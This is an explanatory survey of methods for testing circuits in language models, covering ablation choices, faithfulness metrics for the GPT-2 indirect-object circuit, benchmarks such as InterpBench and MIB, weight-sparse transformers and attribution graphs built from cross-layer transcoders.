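Replacing a component's activations with values from another prompt, an average over prompts, or zeros removes different information. Suppose every prompt in the experiment is a sentence whose next word is a name. Values from another of these sentences remove the information about which name fits this one, but keep the information that a name comes next. An average over the sentences also keeps that information. Zeros remove it, and they may also be values that the component never takes in normal use, in which case the later layers receive inputs unlike any in training.

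### The indirect-object circuit

The most studied circuit in a language model is the one GPT-2 small uses to complete the sentence about John, Mary and the bottle of milk with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. In their account, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and others use this to reduce attention to "John" at the end of the sentence. The "name mover" heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

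A language model gives every possible next token a score called a logit. Wang and colleagues found that the correct name's logit exceeded the other name's by an average of 3.56 in the full model. They then replaced the outputs of the heads outside the circuit with their averages over similar sentences that had three different names instead of a repeated one. The average difference changed by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

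The 26 heads achieved this with all of the MLP blocks still running. When Wang and colleagues removed every MLP block after the first, the model could no longer do the task. The heads are therefore nearly enough for the task if the other components between them stay in place.

They defined two further criteria, because a circuit can match the model's output and still leave out much of what the model does. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only the circuit C is intact, F(M) the same for the full model M, and C∖K the circuit with a set of components K removed.

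- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of the circuit's components.
- Minimality: for every component v of the circuit there is a set K for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large, so that v makes a difference at least when the components in K are missing.

The completeness test addresses OR gates, where either of two pathways is enough to produce the right answer. A circuit that includes only one of them is still perfectly faithful. But if that pathway is removed from both the circuit and the full model, the circuit has nothing left while the model still answers correctly. The large gap in performance shows that the circuit was missing the other pathway. Backup heads in GPT-2 cause a similar problem. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name mover heads, the backup heads compensated, and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

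Nobody can check completeness for every K, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues found only small gaps when they tried random subsets and whole groups of heads with the same function. When they built K one head at a time to maximize the gap, they found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads with different functions, and Wang and colleagues could not explain them. The circuit did better on minimality, though the effect of some heads was only about 1% of the original difference.

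They also tried a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and a few heads that lower the score of the correct name. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's. By this measure it was more faithful than the larger circuit, so a researcher who reported only faithfulness would have chosen it, but random removals quickly showed that it was less complete.

Besides using ablation, Wang and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the prompt. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John, the name already repeated, the rate was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing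 about the circuit.

### How the ablation changes the score

Researchers now often put faithfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference, N the full network, C the circuit and ∅ the network with every component ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the network, and 0 means that it does no better than nothing at all.

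Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated and 3.3 for the circuit. The circuit's score is then (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. Now suppose another kind of ablation gives a logit difference of −1.0 with everything ablated and 1.5 for the circuit. The full model's logit difference is still 4.0, since nothing in it is ablated. The same circuit now scores (1.5 + 1.0) / (4.0 + 1.0) = 2.5 / 5.0 = 0.5, although only the values it receives from the ablated components have changed.

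Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found differences of this kind in practice. They compared seven published circuit studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then took the indirect-object circuit and varied the procedure one choice at a time:

- Wang and colleagues had replaced whole components. Replacing only the connections outside the circuit gave much higher scores.
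- Resampling gave lower scores than averages, although the difference was statistically clear only for whole components.
- Wang and colleagues had specified at which word each head does its work. Ignoring this and keeping the heads intact at every position did not give the same score as respecting it, and Miller and colleagues found consistently lower scores when their ablation made no distinction between positions.
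- Averages over a larger set of sentences gave higher scores than averages over a smaller one.

The original procedure gave a score of 87%, while others gave scores above 100% or below 0%. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the correct name more strongly than the full model does, which can happen when the ablation removes components that work against the right answer. The procedure closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed, which ablated connections at specific word positions, had a median score well above 100%.

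Even the order of averaging and dividing changes a circuit's score. For example, suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.2, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 0.6. Averaging first gives 1.8 / 2.1, or 86%. Dividing first gives 75% and 300%, which average 188%. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data, where a few individual prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. They conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. Part of this spread comes from dividing by small numbers, but a circuit that is too strong on some prompts and too weak on others can still have a good average.

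Miller and colleagues treat the ablation as part of the definition of the task, so they don't recommend a single correct one. A researcher who wants to know how GPT-2 chooses between two names, given that a name comes next, should use averages, while one who also wants the mechanism that makes the model expect a name should use zeros. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the ablation, and two researchers can disagree about a circuit even if they agree about the network.

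### Networks whose mechanism researchers know

A good way to check a circuit test is to apply it to a network whose mechanism is known. Tracr makes such networks by compiling a short program into the weights of a small transformer, with no training, so the program is the correct explanation of how the network works.

Even in a compiled network, the correct circuit depends on the ablation. Miller and colleagues describe one that reports, at each position in a text, what share of the characters so far were an "x". One of its attention heads receives each character's position directly from the input. Positions are the same in every text, so resampling replaces them with identical values and the connection seems unnecessary. Replacing them with zeros removes the information, and the network fails. Earlier work had tested search methods that relied on resampling against the circuit needed under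 zero ablation, so the methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit needed under resampling as the correct answer, and had all the methods search over connections, three of them recovered it perfectly.

Compiled transformers also differ from trained ones in that most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained networks to follow a known algorithm in *InterpBench*. They decided in advance which component should hold which variable, made the same interchange interventions on the algorithm and the network, and penalised differences between the two outputs. This still allows other components to carry out part of the computation, so their stricter method also swaps the values of components that should play no role and penalises any change in the output. The resulting collection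 has 86 networks, of which 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit.

Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these networks to compare automatic methods for finding circuits. The methods differ in how they decide what to keep:

- ACDC works backwards from the output, ablates one connection at a time and drops those that make little difference.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of all connections at once from gradients, which show how the output would respond to a very small change.
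- EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages gradients over several steps between two inputs, because an estimate from a small change can be wrong for a large one.
- Subnetwork probing learns a mask that switches off as much as possible while keeping the output the same.

Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC) clearly beat subnetwork probing applied to whole components, although an earlier comparison had been inconclusive. Edge attribution patching (EAP) did poorly, but its integrated-gradients variant (EAP-IG) came close to ACDC.

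These results are probably more relevant to ordinary models than results on compiled networks. Gupta and colleagues also trained networks in the usual way on 11 tasks, and the effects of ablation on those networks were closer to its effects on the InterpBench networks than on the compiled ones. But the InterpBench networks are small, and most do a single simple task. Their training also pushes each variable into its own component, which isn't guaranteed to happen in a language model. A method could do well on them and still fail on a network that spreads its computation across more components.

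### Comparing methods on MIB

Mueller and colleagues built the benchmark MIB to compare methods on the same tasks, models and pairs of prompts. One track scores methods for finding circuits on the indirect-object task, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

Any method can produce a more faithful circuit by including more of the network, so MIB measures faithfulness at many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. If C_k is the circuit with a share k of the connections, the distance between circuit and model is

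CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, with k running from 0 to 1.

A perfect score is 0. A circuit that outperforms the model scores worse, since the aim is to reproduce what the model does, including its mistakes. MIB has a separate score, the area under f, for researchers who want only the components that help performance.

The table gives CMD for three combinations of task and model. The last column is for an InterpBench-style network with a known indirect-object circuit, and it gives the probability that a connection in the true circuit ranks above one outside it. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

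| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect object (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, indirect object (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice (lower is better) | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection separately | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, steps between inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
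| EAP-IG, steps between activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The EAP-IG methods did best overall, and nearly every method beat a random ranking in most settings. Mueller and colleagues take this as a sign of real progress. Patching each connection separately should in theory be more accurate than EAP, which only approximates it. Patching did best on GPT-2 but poorly elsewhere, perhaps because it is so slow that the researchers had to run it on fewer examples. It also measures connections one at a time, and the effect of removing two together can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

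The scores in the last column don't closely track the others. Information flow routes, a method that looks for similarity between what one component writes and what another reads, produced unfaithful circuits in GPT-2 and Qwen, but it ranked the connections of the known circuit as well as one version of EAP-IG did. This result comes from a single small network and may be an exception. Still, it is a reason not to treat a good faithfulness score as proof that a method has found the right connections.

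MIB's results also support Miller and colleagues' point about matching ablations. MIB tests all circuits by resampling from a fixed partner prompt. On GPT-2, EAP scored 0.03 when it used the same partner prompts to search for the circuit, and a worse 0.29 when it used averages. The second circuit might have scored better in a test that also used averages.

The other track tests whether a method can find a particular variable inside the network, such as the carried digit in an addition. In 17 + 25, the ones digits add to 12, so the network should carry a 1. In 30 + 47, there is nothing to carry. If the experimenter copies the carry variable from the second sum into the first, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is again interchange intervention accuracy.

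For a multiple-choice question, the hypothesis is that the model first computes the position of the correct answer and then looks up its letter. On easy science questions with the model Gemma-2 2B, the scores for the position variable were as follows:

| Where the method looks for the variable | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace found by distributed alignment search | 76% | 88% |
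| Selected neurons | 63% | 80% |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 54% | 70% |
| The whole activation | 43% | 74% |

Distributed alignment search has an advantage because it uses the proposed algorithm to construct its subspace, while the other methods can only choose among existing units. The comparison between neurons and sparse autoencoder features is fairer, and across the benchmark the features were no better than the neurons, at least for these variables.

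No method found the carried digit reliably. In Gemma-2 the scores were at chance, and in Llama-3.1 8B the best score was 65%. Mueller and colleagues suggest the models may not use such a variable, or may store it in a form the methods can't detect.

### Circuits of equal size

MIB and InterpBench compare search methods. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines the score that people use to choose between circuits after the search. It compares pairs of circuits of exactly the same size, so that neither can score higher by including more of the network. Four of its tasks come from earlier studies of trained language models, and ten come from InterpBench.

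Geng and colleagues give each circuit two scores. The faithfulness score F is the negative of the KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, between the full network's output and the circuit's. They calculated it on 100 prompts, with resampling, averages or zeros. The behavioural score Q is the share of 100 other prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full network, and it always uses resampling. On one task, Greater-Than, the model has to complete a span of years, and Q instead counts valid answers, such as numbers above 32 for a span that starts in 1732. Geng and colleagues call a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the lower Q has the higher F.

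They first made circuits by hand, taking the known or published circuit for each task and swapping some of its parts for the same number from elsewhere in the network. The swaps ranged from a single part to three quarters of the circuit. With resampling, F misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of edited circuits on the four language-model tasks. On Greater-Than, the rate was 4.4% with resampling, 6.2% with averages and 53.4% with zeros. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the circuit with the better faithfulness score gave valid answers about 26 percentage points less often.

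Zeros were the worst choice elsewhere, but they did better than averages when Geng and colleagues compared the published indirect-object circuit with edited versions of it. F misranked 3.9% of the pairs with zeros and 33.9% with averages.

They then ran four search methods on every task with 30 random seeds each, which gave 1,680 circuits. The table shows how often F misranked two circuits from the same method on the four language-model tasks. The last column is the average difference in Q among the pairs misranked under resampling.

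| Search method | Resampling | Averages | Zeros | Average loss in Q, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

Geng and colleagues compute Q by running the circuit with everything outside it resampled, as in an ordinary faithfulness test. Q is therefore not an independent record of what the network does, and if resampling distorts how a circuit behaves, it distorts Q as well. A misranked pair means that two scores disagree. In the first column, both scores use resampling but differ in the prompts and in whether they compare probabilities or answers. In the other columns, they also differ in the ablation.

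The losses in the last column are also small. Geng and colleagues ran each test prompt with three different replacement prompts, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a loss of 0.9 to 2.0 points is about three to six answers out of 300. Some disagreement of this size would probably occur by chance between any two sets of 100 prompts. Larger losses occurred but were rare. Geng and colleagues also calculated F from logit differences and from probability differences. Across all ablations, all three versions of F ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between search results, and in 144 of those the loss was at least five points.

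Geng and colleagues defend Q by noting that the known circuits in InterpBench score between 97.3% and 100%, and that Q generally falls as they replace more of a circuit. Q works less well for some tasks. The published circuit for completing Python documentation agreed with its model on only 34% of answers, and some search methods found circuits that scored slightly higher.

The clearest failure of a faithfulness score in their data doesn't depend on Q. In one InterpBench network, they replaced three quarters of the known circuit's connections with others, in 30 different ways. All 30 altered circuits had better faithfulness scores than the known one with zeros, but none did with resampling. A likely reason is that InterpBench's training allows components outside the known circuit to add a constant amount to the output, which zeros remove and resampling preserves. Miller and colleagues found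 the same problem in compiled networks.

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. The parts of a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the network. During the test they receive replacement signals, which changes what they compute. One circuit may tolerate the replacements better than another without being closer to the original mechanism.

To test this, they selected 100 pairs that F had misranked on both sets of prompts, with a difference in Q of at least half a point. For each pair, they restored some of the replaced signals to their values in the intact network and checked whether F now ranked the circuit with the higher Q first. They tried up to 50 different restorations per pair on one set of prompts, then confirmed the successful ones on the other set. This reversed the ranking in 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 in which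 the original ablation was resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough, and these were often the inputs to a single component.

This is good evidence that the rankings depend on the replaced signals, since the circuits stayed the same. It is weaker evidence that the restored ranking is the right one. With 50 attempts, a search can find a change that reverses a close comparison, although the check on new prompts excludes reversals that worked only by chance on the first set. How much the 96 cases show about the cause also depends on how often the same search would reverse a correct ranking. Geng and colleagues accept that a restored signal may give a circuit information it could not compute itself, and that a circuit can have a high Q without containing the actual mechanism. They don't propose restoration as a new score.

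A large difference in faithfulness between two circuits is some reason to prefer the more faithful one if the difference persists across several types of ablation. A small difference under one type is not a good reason to prefer either circuit, and a preference based only on zero ablation is particularly weak.

### Readable circuits in weight-sparse models

All of these tests try to isolate part of a network that has already been trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) try to make this easier by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron has only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

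They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, an algorithm learned which components it could replace with their average values while keeping the error low. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar overall prediction error. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One part detects a quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the string.

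Gao and colleagues also tested whether the circuit was necessary for the task. When they ablated only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. This finding concerns how readable the individual weights are, not whether a particular circuit shows how the full model does a task.

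There is evidence that pruning sometimes finds a circuit for a behaviour the model never learned. A 2026 replication trained weight-sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that they usually have smaller circuits, which also looked interpretable. It then tested the pruning algorithm on a meaningless task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The algorithm found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. The model had no reason to have learned the meaningless rule, so the pruning must have created the behaviour by choosing what to remove.

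Some circuits for sensible tasks also worked differently from the model they came from. In the full model, one attention head attended to the earlier name to choose the pronoun. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every word, and this worked only because the remaining nodes were inactive on everything except names. In another circuit, a node that responded to men's names in the full model responded to women's names after pruning.

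A third example used sentences with two people, where the correct pronoun referred to the first. Every sentence used for pruning had one man and one woman, so a circuit could get the right answer by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second method. Many of the pruned circuits did rely on it and failed completely on same-gender sentences, even though they had passed the test used to select them.

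These experiments replaced components with zeros because this gave smaller circuits. Gao and colleagues had replaced them with averages, which might have produced more faithful circuits. The results therefore count against selecting circuits only for small size and low error, and less clearly against the circuits that Gao and colleagues published. They don't show that weight-sparse training itself is a mistake.

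Gao and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on pruning. Their circuit for closing nested lists of brackets estimates the depth of nesting by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. If the full model does this too, a long list should dilute the signal and cause errors. The unpruned model did fail on longer lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This circuit therefore led to a correct prediction about the full model, which would have been unlikely if the pruning algorithm had merely selected convenient parts. However, sparse models are very inefficient to train and run. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and their attempts to use them to explain existing models are still preliminary.

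## Attribution graphs and the substitute models they are drawn from

Weight-sparse training produces new models that are easier to read, but most people want explanations of existing models. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) keep the existing model and train a more readable substitute for part of it. For a given prompt, they then draw an attribution graph, which shows how the substitute's features influenced one another and the next word. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude chatbots. They applied the method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024.

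### Replacing the MLP blocks

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations at one place in a network, so it doesn't show how an MLP block turns one set of features into another. A transcoder predicts the block's output from its input, using a few active features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to trace circuits through MLP blocks.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer's MLP block and of every later one. If x_l is the residual stream at layer l, the activations of that layer's features are

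a_l = JumpReLU(E_l x_l),

where E_l is a learned matrix and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The estimate of the MLP output at layer l is

ŷ_l = D_{1→l} a_1 + D_{2→l} a_2 + … + D_{l→l} a_l,

where each D is another learned matrix. Training makes the squared difference between ŷ_l and the real output small at every layer, and penalises active features to keep them few.

Letting each feature write to several layers makes the graphs shorter, because a network often strengthens the same signal across successive layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The CLT merged them into features in the first layer.

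The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The one for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. When the researchers ran the 18-layer model with the CLT in place of its MLP blocks, its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so the figure excludes the easiest predictions.

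### Drawing the graph for one prompt

A substitute that agrees with the model half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much information each position takes from the others, and the factors by which it rescales its activations. The corrected version uses these recorded values as constants. At every layer and position, they also add the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's estimate. These differences appear in the graph as error nodes, which have no interpretation and only outgoing arrows.

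With all this fixed, a feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from the prompt's tokens, earlier features and error nodes. The arrow from a source s to a target t has the value

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t),

where a_s is the activation of the source and w the weight of the connection. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature. It contributes 1.0. If a "capital" feature adds 0.6 and an error node takes away 0.2, the total is 1.4, and "say Austin" is active if its threshold is lower than that.

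Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every arrow and rescale the arrows into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on each other node along paths of any length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the arrows. They acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary.

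In the last step, the researchers manually label each remaining feature and combine features with similar roles into "supernodes". For example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but the researchers combine them because only the initial D matters when the model is forming an acronym. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. The simplified diagram that most readers see therefore reflects a person's judgement about which differences matter on that prompt.

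### Why an exact match says little about the steps

With the error nodes included, the substitute's output exactly matches the model's. This would be true of any transcoder, even one whose features were all inactive, because the error nodes would then supply the whole MLP output.

A network and its substitute can respond differently to a change even when an error term makes their outputs match beforehand. Suppose part of a network computes x², and its substitute computes 3x. At x = 2, the network gives 4 and the substitute gives 6, so an error term of −2 corrects the substitute's output to 4. If an experimenter raises x to 3 and leaves the error term alone, the network gives 9 and the corrected substitute gives 7.

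The share of influence that comes from error nodes shows how much of the computation the features leave unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues measure it with two scores. The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens and runs through features, rather than starting at an error node. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, averaged across nodes and weighted by their influence. If features supply 80% of the output's input and tokens supply 70% of the features' input, with error nodes supplying the rest, the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and the completeness score is between 0.7 and 0.8.

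On one example prompt, the CLT graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. Newer designs have replacement scores similar to the CLT graph's. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four designs on 100 prompts, and the best averaged 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement, so error nodes were still the source of about 38% of the influence.

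These scores are for graphs before pruning. On another prompt, pruning to 55 nodes reduced completeness to 0.70, and pruning to 27 reduced it to 0.58. Ameisen and colleagues don't score their simplified diagrams, because the diagrams leave out necessary but unsurprising parts, such as features for "this is a math problem". Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, give a completeness of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30 for one graph that a person had simplified to 21 features in five groups. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) finds a similar gap in earlier circuits made of SAE features, where the ones that researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21 under mean ablation.

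### Comparing predicted and observed effects

Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether the graphs predict the effects of interfering with the original model. For 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured how much the later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence calculated from the graph was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked all the effects correctly by size. This is good evidence that strong connections in the graph tend to be strong in the model. But the comparison used absolute values, so it doesn't show whether the graph correctly distinguishes features that promote later features from those that suppress them.

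A harder test compared the corrected substitute as a whole with the original model. The researchers made the same change to both and tracked its effects from layer to layer. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The agreement got much worse over further layers. Larger CLTs reconstructed the activations more accurately but did no better on this test, and perhaps slightly worse. A lower reconstruction error is therefore not evidence that a CLT follows the model's steps more closely.

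For individual case studies, the researchers inhibit a supernode and check whether the nodes after it weaken. Suppose the graph shows that A excites B, B excites C, and C makes a word more likely. The experiment keeps the same fixed weights and attention patterns that the researchers used to calculate the arrow from A to B. Inhibiting A will therefore nearly always weaken B, so the informative result is whether C and the word's probability also change.

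The researchers also had some freedom in how they ran these experiments. They usually tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Setting features to zero often changed too little, so they used negative multiples of the features' usual values. In the acronym example, inhibiting one supernode at −1 times its normal activation had only a minor effect on the output, but −5 times had a clear one. The researchers suggest that they have to overcompensate because a supernode captures only part of the mechanism. A successful experiment is therefore better evidence of an effect's direction than of its normal size.

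An experiment on how Haiku adds 36 + 59 shows how coarse predictions from a graph can be. The graph has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Inhibiting the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the first pathway and left the others mostly intact, as predicted. Haiku then answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, inhibiting "ends in 9" should have produced 92, but the answer was 91.

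### From Dallas to Austin

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of behaviour in Haiku. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could work out the state and then its capital, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

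The graph contains both routes. "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, which promote "say Austin" features and the word "Austin" itself. Features for the word "capital" promote "say a capital" features, which also lead to "Austin". Other arrows run directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

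| Arrow | Evidence from interventions | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" to "Texas" | Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas", and the model named other state capitals | The effect on "Texas" may be guaranteed by the method, but the effect on the answer is not |
| "capital" to "say a capital" | Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged | The effect on "say a capital" may also be guaranteed |
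| "say a capital" to "Austin" | Inhibiting "say a capital" led to words that are not capitals | How much of the effect passes through "say Austin" |
| "Texas" to "Austin" | Replacing "Texas" with "California" features changed the answer to "Sacramento" | How strongly the model relies on this route when nobody interferes |
| "Dallas" directly to "Austin" | None that separates it from the route through "Texas" | Whether the model uses this shortcut |

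Replacing Texas with California is the most convincing test. The California features came from a similar prompt about Oakland, and after the swap the model gave the specific answer that the two-step account predicts. This shows that features for a state can determine which capital the model names. But because the researchers could make the inserted features as strong as they needed, the test does not show how much the model normally relies on the two steps and how much on the shortcut. Places other than US states sometimes required larger insertions.

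### Prompts the method does not explain

Lindsey and colleagues report "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". They say the share is hard to quantify, and it depends on which prompts they chose and what they counted as satisfying. The figure is still a useful warning about the published graphs, which come from the successes. Even in those cases, they say they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

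Many failures involve attention. The graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show that information moved from one word to another but not why. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt", the graph traces the model's prediction of "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". It omits the useful explanation, which is that an attention head attended to the word that had followed "Aunt" before. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but omits how the model identified 1945 as correct.

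Error nodes can also hide the important part of a computation. When Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had activated the refusal features.

Attribution graphs omit inactive features by default, even though a feature's inactivity may explain an answer. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active unless something suppresses them, as features for familiar names do. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher has to know why these features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", but this method requires some idea of what to compare.

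It is also risky to assume that a step missing from the graph did not happen in the model. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned rhyme before the start of a line in about half of the poems they examined. For the rest, they could not tell whether the model had not planned a rhyme or the CLT had no features for the planned words.

A graph applies to one prompt and is difficult to extend to others. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say 'during'" feature was active on only some of the prompts, so graphs for two of them may not contain the same nodes. The CLT's weights are the same for every prompt, but many of the strongest connections join features that are never active together and so probably have no effect.

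### Can a cross-layer transcoder skip steps?

A CLT shortens graphs by merging repeated signals, but it might also merge distinct steps. Ameisen and colleagues noticed this possibility in the Copenhagen example. With separate transcoders, Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other over several layers, but the CLT graph did not show this.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates the problem in a small network whose steps are known. The network computes whether both a ≠ b and c ≠ d. Its first layer makes the two comparisons, and its second layer combines them. A trained CLT reproduced both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features were ever active. Instead, four first-layer features each detected one of the four input combinations for which the answer is "true", and contributed the answer directly.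 A graph based on this CLT would show a single step, although the real network needs its second layer to compute the answer.

The penalty on active features encourages single features that write to several layers. For each feature, the penalty depends on the combined length of everything it writes to all layers. A feature that writes with a strength of 1 to each of two layers has a combined length of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. Two features that each write to one of those layers with the same strength have a total length of 2. If both versions rebuild the activations equally well, training favours the single feature.

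The small network has only 16 possible inputs, so a few features can serve as a lookup table. A language model would need far more features to skip a step for every combination of words, so representing the real intermediate steps could take fewer features. The Dallas graph came from a CLT and included "Texas", so CLTs do not skip every step.

The evidence from language models is preliminary. In GPT-2 small, a CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, whereas separate transcoders had similar numbers throughout. This result is inconclusive because correctly merging repeated signals should also cause some shift towards early layers.

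In a more specific case, Gemma-2-2B continues a well-known software licence with the word "sell". A graph from separate transcoders included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. The CLT graph had no equivalent, which suggested that the model had memorised the text. Steering against the verb features changed "sell" to "selling", and it had a similar effect on an invented licence that the model could not have memorised. The model therefore seems to contain a general step that the CLT missed. However, nobody knows the true mechanism, and although the experiment shows that these features can change the form of the verb, it doesn't show how much the model normally relies on them.

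An intermediate step in a CLT graph that holds up when tested by an intervention is better evidence than the absence of such a step. The direct arrow from "Dallas" to "Austin" could reflect a shortcut that Haiku memorised or a series of steps that the CLT merged.

### Open tools and replications

Outside researchers can draw these graphs for models with public weights. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) provides a free program, tested on models of up to 14 billion parameters, with tools for labelling nodes and intervening on them. Two of its four authors also worked on the original method. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents another library. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapts the method to models that process images, though human experts still work out the final circuit.

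Experiments with these open models show that single nodes are hard to test. According to *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), most CLT features had no effect when ablated one at a time. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had any effect when ablated alone. An intervention on a group of features can therefore support a claim about the group without supporting each feature's label.

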